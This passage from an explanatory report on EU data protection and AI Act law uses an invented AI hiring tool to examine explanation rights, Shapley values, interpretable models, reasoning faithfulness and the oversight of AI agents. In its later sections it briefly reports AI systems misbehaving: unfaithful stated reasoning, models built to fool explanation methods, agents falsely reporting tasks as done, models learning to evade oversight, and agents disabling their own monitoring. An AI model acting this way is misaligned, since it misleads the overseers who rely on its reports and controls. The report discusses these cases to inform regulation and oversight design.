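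The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. In the hiring example, the applicant might be told that the score would have been 63 instead of 34 if the tool had read the dates of one job correctly. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK. It also required the agency to explain the difference between the favourable result it had shown her and the one that had kept her from getting the contract.

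The judgment did not adopt the expert's list. This disappoints anyone who hoped to recalculate their own score, but it probably serves most people better, because few applicants could use a formula and almost anyone can spot a missing date.

#### Weighing a claimed trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet relied on an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their personal data where access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state may not decide in advance how the right of access is balanced against the protection of those secrets.

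A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but only of what the person needs to exercise their rights effectively. It should inform them in a way that protects the secret where possible, but it must not leave them with no information.

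If the software firm objects to revealing how its tool weights work experience, the authority could examine the weights and let the employer tell the applicant only that the unreadable dates lowered her score by 29 points. She would learn what she needs to know, and a competitor could not rebuild the tool from that one figure.

This is a clear change for credit agencies in Germany. Blasek (2025) recalls that in 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, applying older law, had put SCHUFA's secrets, including its formula, weights and method of forming comparison groups, ahead of transparency. The CJEU was interpreting the GDPR, so its procedure does not automatically apply to a request under Article 86 of the AI Act. A court would have good reason to use it there too, since Article 86 contains no procedure and employers will also invoke secrecy.

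### National rulings since the two judgments

German and Austrian decisions have made the right stronger in some respects and harder to use in others. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment of a Bavarian regional court, makes SCHUFA easier to apply. The court presumes that an agency's scores strongly influence the decisions of a business that pays for them, unless someone rebuts this. Employers also pay for hiring tools because they intend to follow them, so a rejected applicant could argue for the same presumption, although other courts need not accept it.

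The most detailed ruling comes from Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025). A man had applied through an agent for an electricity and gas contract. Within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The supplier had requested his score from the credit agency KSV1870. The supplier received up to 10,000 applications a month and argued that people could not check them all.

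KSV1870 made the arguments that SCHUFA had made, calling its score a simple recommendation and its method a trade secret. The authority rejected them. It found that calculating and transmitting the score had breached Article 22, and prohibited the agency from scoring the man for automated decisions without his consent. The authority dismissed the claim that the supplier had also breached Article 22, but ordered both companies to explain themselves within four weeks. The explanations had to:

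- identify the data used and the mathematical or statistical principles of the calculation
- show how much each input mattered and how it influenced the result
- describe how the score could affect a contract
- be easy for an average person to find and understand

The authority also reasoned that no human could have checked the documents, queried the database, decided and written the rejection in the one minute it took. An employer whose recruiters confirm rejections after four seconds should expect an authority to reason the same way.

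The privacy organisation noyb represented the complainant, but the dispute still took far longer than his search for an electricity supplier. The supplier eventually offered him a contract on other terms, but by then he had already signed a less favourable one with a competitor. A rejected job applicant faces the same problem, since the employer will usually have filled the post before any authority decides the case.

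Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited Article 15(1)(h) to cases where an automated decision about the person was actually made, not merely possible. In the case before it, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court upheld the order because such scores could lead to an automatic refusal. The higher court overturned that judgment in June 2026.

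This is a reasonable reading of the text, but people often need the information to find out whether an automated decision took place. Rejected applicants are better off than the mail-order customer because they know they were rejected and learn from the notice under Article 26(11) that a tool was involved. They still have to show that the tool rather than the recruiter decided, and they need the log to do that.

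The case law is still developing. In *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, Kellner and Legath (2025) noted another request for a CJEU preliminary ruling on automated credit scoring. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. In *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) expected negotiations to last at least two to three years, so the present GDPR rules will probably still apply when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

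### Two explanations for a rejected applicant

Applicant R-7Q4K scored 34, was below the cut-off of 60 and asks why. Many employers would be inclined to send something like this invented letter:

> Thank you for your interest in our company. We use an AI-supported system that considers your qualifications, experience and other relevant factors. Your profile did not match our requirements closely enough. One of our recruiters made the final decision. We cannot give further details because the scoring method is our supplier's trade secret.

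This vague letter would probably fail. The applicant cannot tell from "other relevant factors" which of her data the tool used or what lowered her score, so she does not know what to correct. The employer also decides the question of secrecy itself, although the Court reserved that decision for an authority or a court. The sentence about the recruiter is true but misleading, because the recruiter never opened the application.

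A more detailed letter might meet the standard:

> On 14 March 2028 we rejected your application for the post of office administrator. A screening tool gave it 34 points out of 100. The tool recommends rejection below 60 points, and a recruiter confirmed the rejection without opening your application. The tool compared the job titles, employment dates, qualifications and languages in your CV with past applications and estimated how likely our recruiters would have been to invite you. It does not use your name or date of birth, although employment dates can suggest a person's age. Your score was lowered most by unread dates and a missing certificate. The tool could not read the dates of your last job, so it left out four years of experience. With the correct dates you would have scored 63. You also listed no bookkeeping certificate. With a certificate but the dates still unread, you would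 have scored 45. A recruiter who was not involved before will now read your application in full. You can tell us by 30 April if anything above is wrong or if you would like to add something. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

The Datenschutzbehörde's four requirements show where the letters differ.

| Requirement | Vague letter | Detailed letter |
|---|---|---|
| Data and principles of calculation | Two broad categories and "other relevant factors" | Four kinds of data and a comparison with past applications |
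| Influence of each input | Nothing | 29 points for the dates, 11 for the certificate |
| Effect of the score | Unclear | Recommended rejection below 60, which the recruiter confirmed |
| Easy to understand | Yes, but with almost no content | Yes |

The detailed letter would also satisfy Article 86, because it explains what the tool and the recruiter each did. It could still fall short under the GDPR, because it covers only the two largest influences on the score, and a strict authority could also ask about job titles and languages. The letter must also be accurate, because the Court requires the employer to describe the procedure "actually applied". The employer therefore has to run the application through the version of the tool that rejected it and give reasons that match what the model did.

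The time needed to answer requests is a weaker objection than it looks. If one rejected applicant in fifty asked, the employer would have to write 360 letters a year, which would take 180 hours at half an hour each. The software firm could reduce that considerably by building the re-scoring into the tool.

Employers have a stronger reason to prefer the vague letter. If they admit that nobody opened the application, they give the applicant evidence that the decision was automated and perhaps unlawful. Hiding this is also risky, because the applicant can request the log entries as her personal data and compare them with the letter. The safest course is to have recruiters read the applications, so that an honest letter doesn't give applicants evidence against the employer.

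### Discrimination that individual explanations do not reveal

Even a perfect letter explains only one case. Suppose, as before, that the tool rejects 350 of the 500 suitable applicants over 50. Each of the 350 could receive a truthful, plausible explanation, such as a missing certificate or too few recent jobs, without learning that the tool rejects suitable younger applicants less than half as often.

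Critics of individual rights conclude that explanations leave the work to the people least able to do it. That criticism is fair for discrimination, but the letters can still be useful. The unreadable dates were an error in a single application, and comparing groups might never have revealed it.

Applicants could pool their letters with the help of a trade union or an organisation such as noyb. If dozens of older applicants had all lost points for "too few recent jobs", that would be worth investigating. But the collection would include only rejected applicants who asked for a letter, so it could not show how the tool treats everyone else.

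The employer can make the comparison directly. It does not know who was suitable, but it knows whom the tool recommended. Suppose that 4,000 of the 20,000 applicants are over 50:

| Age | Applicants | Recommended for advancement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| 50 or under | 16,000 | 1,800 | 11.25% |

Older applicants are less than half as likely to advance. This alone does not prove discrimination, because the older group might contain a smaller share of suitable people. In this example, however, 12.5 per cent of the older group are suitable, against about 9.4 per cent of the younger group. The employer could discover this by having recruiters assess a random sample from each group without seeing the scores.

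The software firm can also test the tool by running the same applications twice, changing only the dates that suggest age. If the tool rejects more of the "older" versions, the dates are part of the cause. This test would miss indirect effects, such as the tool marking people down for listing software that was common twenty years ago, but the comparison of groups would detect them.

Age and sex are ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin, religion and health belong to the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, avoid sharing it with other parties and delete it once they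 have corrected the bias. An employer could therefore check how the tool treats disabled applicants, but could not send the underlying health data to the software firm.

Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but does not require them to. The provider must examine its data for bias, but it sees its test data, not the people who apply to a particular employer. An employer that would rather not know about bias can choose not to calculate the figures in the table above.

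Discrimination law gives a rejected applicant some leverage here. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected for a job that matched her qualifications. It held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could consider the company's complete refusal to provide information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. If a court presumes discrimination, the employer has to prove that it treated the applicant equally, which would require the comparison it chose not to make.

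## Models whose outputs are hard to explain

The detailed letter to applicant R-7Q4K said that unread dates had lowered her score by 29 points. An employer can write that only if somebody can work out what affected the score. With a simple points system, anyone can find this in the rules. A neural network produces its score through millions of small calculations, none of which corresponds neatly to "career gap" or "certificate", so even the engineers who built it may not find the reason by inspecting it.

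### What the Act requires of such a model

The Act allows high-risk systems to use models whose outputs are hard to explain. Article 13 requires output that deployers can interpret. People can interpret a result without understanding everything that produced it, as doctors do with laboratory tests. Article 14(4)(c), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A provider should therefore use good interpretation methods where they exist, but it could argue that none exists yet for its kind of model.

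The software firm has three options, which the table illustrates for an invented applicant who scored 20.

| Option | What the recruiter might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | The rule itself: career gap −10, no certificate −5, both together a further −15 | May be less accurate, especially on free text |
| An explanation computed afterwards | Career gap −17.5, missing certificate −12.5 | May not match how the model works |
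| Evidence about behaviour | In tests, 2 per cent of applicants with scores near 20 were suitable | Gives no reason for this applicant's score |

Evidence about how a tool behaves may be enough for an analyst who monitors the tool as a whole, but a recruiter deciding whether to disregard one score needs more, unless she can also change a detail in the application and rescore it.

### How a Shapley value works

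SHAP is the best-known method for computing an explanation after a model has produced its output. It builds on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. SHAP treats the features of an application as the players and divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among them.

Suppose the average score is 50 and only two features matter. For each combination of features, the method keeps the applicant's own values for those features, fills in the others from a reference group of applicants, and averages the resulting scores.

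| Features taken into account | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Career gap only | 40 |
| Missing certificate only | 45 |
| Both | 20 |

The effect of the career gap depends on when it enters the calculation. If it comes first, the score falls from 50 to 40, a loss of 10. If it comes after the missing certificate, the score falls from 45 to 20, a loss of 25. The Shapley value is the average of the two:

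φ(gap) = ½ × (40 − 50) + ½ × (20 − 45) = −17.5

φ(certificate) = ½ × (45 − 50) + ½ × (20 − 40) = −12.5

Together they make −30, exactly the fall from 50 to 20. For any number of features n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features without feature i, where |S| is the number of features in S and v is the expected score. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so software such as KernelSHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

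A recruiter can see from these figures that the career gap counted for more than the certificate, and can check whether the gap was parental leave. But she can't tell from them whether the penalty is justified, or whether the model uses gaps as a proxy for something else, such as sex.

The −12.5 averages over situations that are not the applicant's, so it is not the number of points she would gain by getting the certificate. It also explains her distance from the average score of 50, not from the 60 below which the tool rejects everyone. To find out what would have got her an interview, the employer has to change the application and run it through the tool again, as in the detailed letter.

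### Conflicting and misleading explanations

The four scores in the example also support other explanations. Taken alone, the career gap lowers the average score by 10 points. Ignoring it in the full application raises the score from 20 to 45, which suggests that the gap lowered the score by 25. The reduction due to the gap can therefore be given as 10, 17.5 or 25 points, and each is a correct answer to a slightly different question.

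Real methods diverge in the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means two methods rank the features identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The paper argues that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so their disagreement alone doesn't prove any of them faulty. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a rejected applicant who receives one list of reasons won't know that another method would have produced a different list. The provider should at least state in the instructions what its figures measure.

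How the provider prepares the data can also affect the explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced the exact values of one feature with broad bands, as a firm might do with years of experience, and left the model unchanged. Depending on the test, SHAP values changed greatly in between 45 and 94 per cent of cases while the predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features barely changed, and the top three stayed the same. LIME, another method, which fits a simple model around each case, changed less but gave less consistent results when repeated. An employer can therefore name the main factors with more confidence than it can give each a numerical score.

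Two models can also reach the same result for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models on 20 datasets. When two models made the same prediction, their top three features differed in at least one place in 76.8 per cent of comparisons and shared no features in 8 per cent. Repeating the calculation ten times on one model gave identical values, so the differences came from the models. If the software firm retrains its tool every year, an applicant who submits the same CV two years in a row could be rejected for a different reason each time.

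A provider can exploit these choices. It could compare the applicant only with others who have career gaps. If missing certificates are as common among them as elsewhere, the average score in this group is 40. Everyone in the group has a gap, so the gap now contributes nothing, and the explanation attributes the whole difference of 20 points to the missing certificate. The model and the score are unchanged, but the explanation no longer contains the evidence that the tool penalises people who took time off to raise children.

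A model can also be built to mislead the methods used to explain it. SHAP and LIME both probe a model with artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated in real cases but not when an input looked artificial, so the explanations pointed to harmless features. An inspector can guard against this by testing the model on pairs of realistic applications.

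Even an accurate explanation can do harm if it makes a wrong answer more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this with product reviews and law school admission questions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A recruiter who sees "career gap −17.5" may feel that somebody has already checked the case.

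### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on such explanations. She argues that an explanation computed afterwards is a second, simpler model of the first. If it always matched the original, the firm could discard the original. If it matched for 95 per cent of the hiring tool's 18,000 recommended rejections, about 900 applicants could receive a false reason, and nobody would know which ones.

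Her other main claim is that firms often lose little or no accuracy by choosing a readable model, at least when the data form a table with meaningful columns. One such model is the generalised additive model, which *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes as a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. The paper finds it still competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. With these terms, the recruiter in the worked example could see that a career gap lowers the score by 10 points, a missing certificate by 5, and the combination by another 15. The Shapley values don't show the combination's effect separately because they split its 15 points equally between the two features.

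A study of pneumonia patients shows why it can be useful to have a model that people can read. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues predicted which patients would die using an additive model, which sums the effects of single features and pairs of features. It assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 85.8 per cent of the time, against 84.6 per cent for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is harder to read. The additive model also made a dangerous mistake by rating patients with asthma as safer than others. They had died less often in the training data, but only because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Doctors could see the mistake on a graph and remove it.

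Newer comparisons are less consistently favourable to interpretable models. The interpretable neural network presented in *XNNTab* (2025) matched the black-box models on two datasets and fell slightly below XGBoost, a widely used method that also combines decision trees, on three others. It beat established interpretable models on nearly every dataset, which suggests a firm using one of those would often give up some accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that models built to use few terms took significantly longer to train. A hiring firm that trains its tool once a year could easily accommodate the extra time.

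A small loss of accuracy might also be worth accepting for a readable model. Suppose a readable version of the hiring tool found 58 per cent of suitable applicants and the current one finds 60 per cent. The readable version would recommend rejecting 840 suitable applicants a year, 40 more than now. If recruiters catch 60 per cent of the current tool's wrong rejections, 320 suitable applicants are still rejected. With the readable tool, recruiters would only need to catch about 62 per cent to keep that number the same.

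It is uncertain whether readable models help recruiters do so. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at spotting its large mistakes, such as its estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

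Some models that count as readable are also hard to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that popular additive models can learn curves too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. Koike restricted the terms that combine two variables to simple shapes and still reached accuracy comparable to standard additive models on six benchmarks. Rudin's argument has nevertheless held up well for tabular data, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) still cites it in support of readable models for high-stakes decisions.

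A CV is free text, though, and nobody has a readable formula for interpreting it. The software firm could use a language model only to extract facts, such as four years of bookkeeping, and then score those facts with a readable model. The extraction would still be hard to explain, but a recruiter could check each fact against the CV in a few seconds. For a hiring tool, this seems better than scoring CVs with one large model and explaining its outputs afterwards, provided the firm tests whether the method misses good candidates whose strengths are not among the facts it extracts.

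### The stated reasoning of language models

Many firms will instead have a language model score the whole application, because it can also give reasons. The model might give an applicant 34 points and write that her bookkeeping experience is limited. This explanation is easy to understand, but it helps the recruiter only if limited experience actually lowered the score. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what determined the answer.

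Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a suggested answer, or hint, to the question. They check whether the hint changes the model's answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. In recruitment, the hint could be a note in the file that a manager dislikes the applicant. The model might lower her score because of the note but discuss her bookkeeping in its reasoning instead.

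Later results are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the study tested only one kind of hint. Other research it reviews found that a model can appear faithful and still leave out key factors, and that some model families' reasoning is much easier to monitor than others'. A result for one supplier's model is therefore weak evidence about another's.

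Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful also seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. It also cites a 2026 study in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A current model can probably score an ordinary CV without writing any steps, so the reasoning it gives for the score may not be faithful. A provider can check whether the model needs the reasoning by asking for the score with and without it, one of the tests that *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. If the two scores are the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.

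A more useful test for the software firm starts from the model's stated reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more consistent, describes changing the factors given as decisive and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly. If the stated reason is a missing certificate, the firm adds one and scores the application again. If the score stays at 34 in 300 of 1,000 such trials, 30 per cent of the stated reasons did not decide the score on their own. The firm could put that figure in the instructions for use. If the score does change, the certificate mattered, but the applicant's age might have mattered too.

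Interpretability research tries to avoid the problem by examining the model's internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these were far shorter than a CV. The model they studied is now old, and later tools may do better. But a provider wanting to explain individual rejections this way would first have to show that the method works on its own system.

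For now, the employer should treat a language model's stated reason as a suggestion of where to look. Changing the application and scoring it again gives stronger evidence of what affected the score.

### AI agents under the three requirements

All of these methods explain a single output, but an AI agent takes many steps on its own and uses other software. Suppose the software firm turns its tool into an agent that reads each application, looks up certificates, asks for missing documents, scores the applicant, books interviews and sends rejections. At 12 actions per application, the agent would take 240,000 actions a year.

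The Act has no separate category for agents. In its undated answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that the existing definitions cover agents and that high-risk agents must meet the same requirements as other high-risk systems, but it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the rule on split products to linked agents, so a scoring agent and a rejecting agent that work together count as one system.

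#### What an agent's log must link

An investigator would learn very little from a list of 240,000 separate actions, because each action may be harmless and the problem may lie in how they connect. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* gives the example of one agent that reads confidential documents about a deal and another that sends messages to a trading desk. Both are authorized to do this. The breach occurs only if information passes from the first agent to the second, and an ordinary log doesn't record that transfer.

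The same could happen in recruitment. One agent reads an applicant's request for wheelchair access so that it can book a suitable room, and another ranks the candidates. To find out whether the disability affected the ranking, an investigator needs a record of what information the ranking agent received and where it came from.

| The log should link each action to | Example for a rejection email |
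|---|---|
| The instruction and authority behind it | The employer allowed the agent to reject applicants below 60 |
| The information it used | The CV and a failed certificate lookup |
| What the agent requested and what happened | The agent asked the mail server to send the email; the server confirmed it |
| The versions in use | Model, tools, permissions and stored memory |
| Any approval | Who approved which exact text, and when |
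| The chance to intervene | Recruiter O-12 could have stopped the email for ten minutes |

AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, recommends recording both the request and the actual result. The difference can be large. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents reported completing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. For approvals, *Agentic process evidence* quotes a security standard that calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision.

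*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* identified bare logs as weak evidence of oversight, and the links in the last row of the table address this weakness. The paper describes a planned experiment on whether experts reach more correct findings with richer records, but reports no results. Article 12 does not expressly require these links, but they are the obvious way to meet its traceability requirement when a decision takes a dozen steps.

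#### How many actions a person can review

At 20 seconds each, approving all 240,000 actions would take 1,333 hours a year. The approvals would probably also provide little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the company replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

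Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automated check, which it sells. Recruiters might also do better than the testers, who were not working on projects of their own. But the testers had equally little at stake early and late in a session, so the decline is more likely due to habit than indifference.

Independent studies also find that people approve too readily. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them, mostly because people had switched to automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In other cases the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Letting people write rules in advance may not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents under such rules carried out 148 actions that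 went beyond their task, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

Reviewing fewer, larger decisions looks more promising. Anthropic's users approved 97 per cent of individual requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposed. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people were reading the plans. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has also argued that people should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

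For many agents this would greatly reduce the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated from nearly a million actions that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That share of the hiring agent's actions would be 1,920 a year, which a person could review in 160 hours at five minutes each. But this agent sends 18,000 rejections, and reviewing those takes 1,500 hours, the same as before the tool became an agent.

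*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. The approval screen should therefore show what the agent has done in similar cases, for example that it has just rejected fifty career changers in a row.

Experienced users often stop approving individual steps and watch the agent instead. Anthropic found that newer users had fully automatic approval on in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Article 14 permits this kind of oversight, but the product has to support it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only 5 of 30 agents offered a mode for watching critical actions live, and that two browser agents gave users no way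 to intervene once a task had started. An employer could hardly use either browser agent to screen job applicants and comply with Article 14.

#### Stopping an agent midway

A tool that only produces scores is simple to stop, but an agent may be halfway through a change when the recruiter presses the stop button. For example, it may have cancelled one applicant's interview to give the slot to another, but not yet sent the second invitation. If it halts at once, neither applicant has an interview. Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state", so the provider has to decide for each task whether the agent should finish the change or undo it.

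Some steps cannot be undone, such as a rejection email that the applicant has already read. Nannini and colleagues argue that if the remaining risk of such a step is unacceptable, a person must be able to intervene beforehand, because checking afterwards is not enough. They also propose holding back only the steps that depend on a disputed action. If a recruiter questions the rejection of applicant R-7Q4K, the agent can go on scoring other people, but it must not give away the last interview slot, which the rejected applicant might need. Once the recruiter decides, the agent should recheck the steps it held back, because the situation may have changed. After a faulty model update, the whole agent still has to stop.

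The person who takes over needs time to understand the situation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long someone takes to respond and gain competent control, what information they receive and what the agent does in the meantime. If the hiring agent acts every two seconds and the recruiter needs 90 seconds to understand an alert, the agent will take another 45 actions unless it pauses.

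The stop function also has to work if the agent does not cooperate. Nannini and colleagues warn that, through training, language models can learn to evade oversight even when their instructions forbid it, and conclude that the limits must be placed outside the model. For example, the employer's mail server could reject all messages from the agent once a recruiter has pressed stop. ABC News reported that agents running on OpenAI's models weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

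#### Whether agents can comply

Legal and technical researchers disagree on whether agents can meet Articles 12 to 14. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) is optimistic and proposes checking each action against the path the agent has taken so far. It regards a logged human decision to approve or reject an action as exactly the oversight the Act envisions. That claim is too strong, because a log of approvals proves little if the approvers would have accepted almost anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the technical design to the provider, so a particular design may help demonstrate compliance but does not guarantee it.

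Nannini and colleagues reach the firmest negative conclusion, that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes after sale in ways the provider cannot trace. Such changes can happen without anyone installing an update, for example when an agent stores memories of earlier cases or finds new ways to combine its tools. A provider that cannot trace them cannot show that the agent still behaves like the one it assessed. The paper dates from April 2026, before the amendment, and treats those requirements as already binding. But the software firm can legally sell such a hiring agent until December 2027, and an agent first sold before then could arguably keep changing in this way for years under the exemption for older systems.

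Technical guidance may not help much at first. Nannini and colleagues note that ISO/IEC DIS 42105, the draft international guidance on human oversight, assumes that a system presents separate outputs to a human reviewer, but cooperating agents do not work that way.

Their conclusion about untraceable drift is convincing, but it doesn't rule out every agent. They suggest saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed. The software firm could make this much easier by starting each application from the same saved state, with a fixed list of tools and no memory of earlier applicants. The agent would learn nothing between cases, but the firm could rerun a disputed application under the conditions in which the agent rejected it.

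## How compliance is checked before and after a system is sold

For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The hiring tool can therefore go on sale without an outsider testing any promise by the software firm that it can rerun a disputed rejection. Independent organisations assess only some biometric systems and some regulated products. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents, and public authorities can inspect it.

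### Internal control by the provider

Under Article 43(2), internal control is the only procedure for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and asylum. The exception is biometrics. Annex VI, in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, sets out three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. This system is the set of written procedures by which the firm designs, tests, documents and corrects its products.
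2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets Articles 8 to 15.
3. It verifies that the way it developed the system, and the way it will monitor the system after sale, match the documentation.

The firm then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the tool's compliance. It also registers the tool and adds the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. For software sold online, the marking can appear on the screen.

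Whoever carries out these checks can see the whole Annex IV file, but the only logs available are from tests because no employer has used the tool yet. The file describes the oversight measures the firm has planned, but nobody can yet observe the recruiters who will confirm rejections after four seconds. A tool can therefore pass internal control and still fail as soon as a busy employer starts using it.

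Annex VI does not require the person who checks the tool to be independent of the people who built it. If the software firm decides that "92 per cent accurate" is all the employer needs to know, nobody outside the firm has to review that decision before the first sale.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment does not count as substantial. If the firm wrote there that it would retrain the tool every January and keep sensitivity above 58 per cent, it could retrain for years without a new assessment. A vaguer plan would allow more changes, and the firm itself judges whether its plan is precise enough.

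### Assessment by a notified body

Outside assessment can be compulsory for biometric systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. The provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If neither exists, or the provider has followed a standard only in part, it must go to a notified body. Annex VII sets out the procedure:

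1. The provider submits its quality management procedures and technical documentation to one notified body, and declares that it has not made the same application to another.
2. The notified body decides whether the procedures meet Article 17.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them.
4. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own.
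5. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.
6. It audits the provider periodically, and the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance.

A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system. As a last resort, the notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters.

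The main advantage of assessment by a notified body over internal control is that the notified body can demand tests. For example, it could ask the provider of a face recognition system to plant false matches and count how many the reviewers catch. But the reviewers would have to be volunteers or the provider's own staff, because the stadium or police force that will use the system has not appointed its reviewers yet.

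Providers can choose their notified body, which might tempt them to look for a lenient one. The Act limits this by requiring notified bodies to inform each other of the certificates they refuse or withdraw.

For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, which will often be the national data protection authority, acts as the notified body. It may later have to investigate a system it approved, and finding a fault could mean admitting that its assessment was wrong.

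An authority may allow a system to be used before its assessment is finished if there are exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, the police may start using a system without permission and request it afterwards. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and discard all the results.

#### Products under Annex I

A medical device or lift with high-risk AI goes through the assessment required by its own product law, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The notified body has the same access to data and the same power to demand tests as under Annex VII. Since the 2026 amendment, the Act has expressly required the assessment to cover the provider's quality management system.

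Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer of an AI product can use this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so the option is unavailable until a complete set exists. A product that falls under both Annex I and Annex III follows the Annex I procedure.

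The evidence available depends on who is checking and when.

| Evidence | Provider, internal control | Notified body | Market surveillance authority, after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Its own complete file | The complete file and the quality management procedures | The complete file |
| Data sets | All that it used | Full access where necessary | Full access where necessary |
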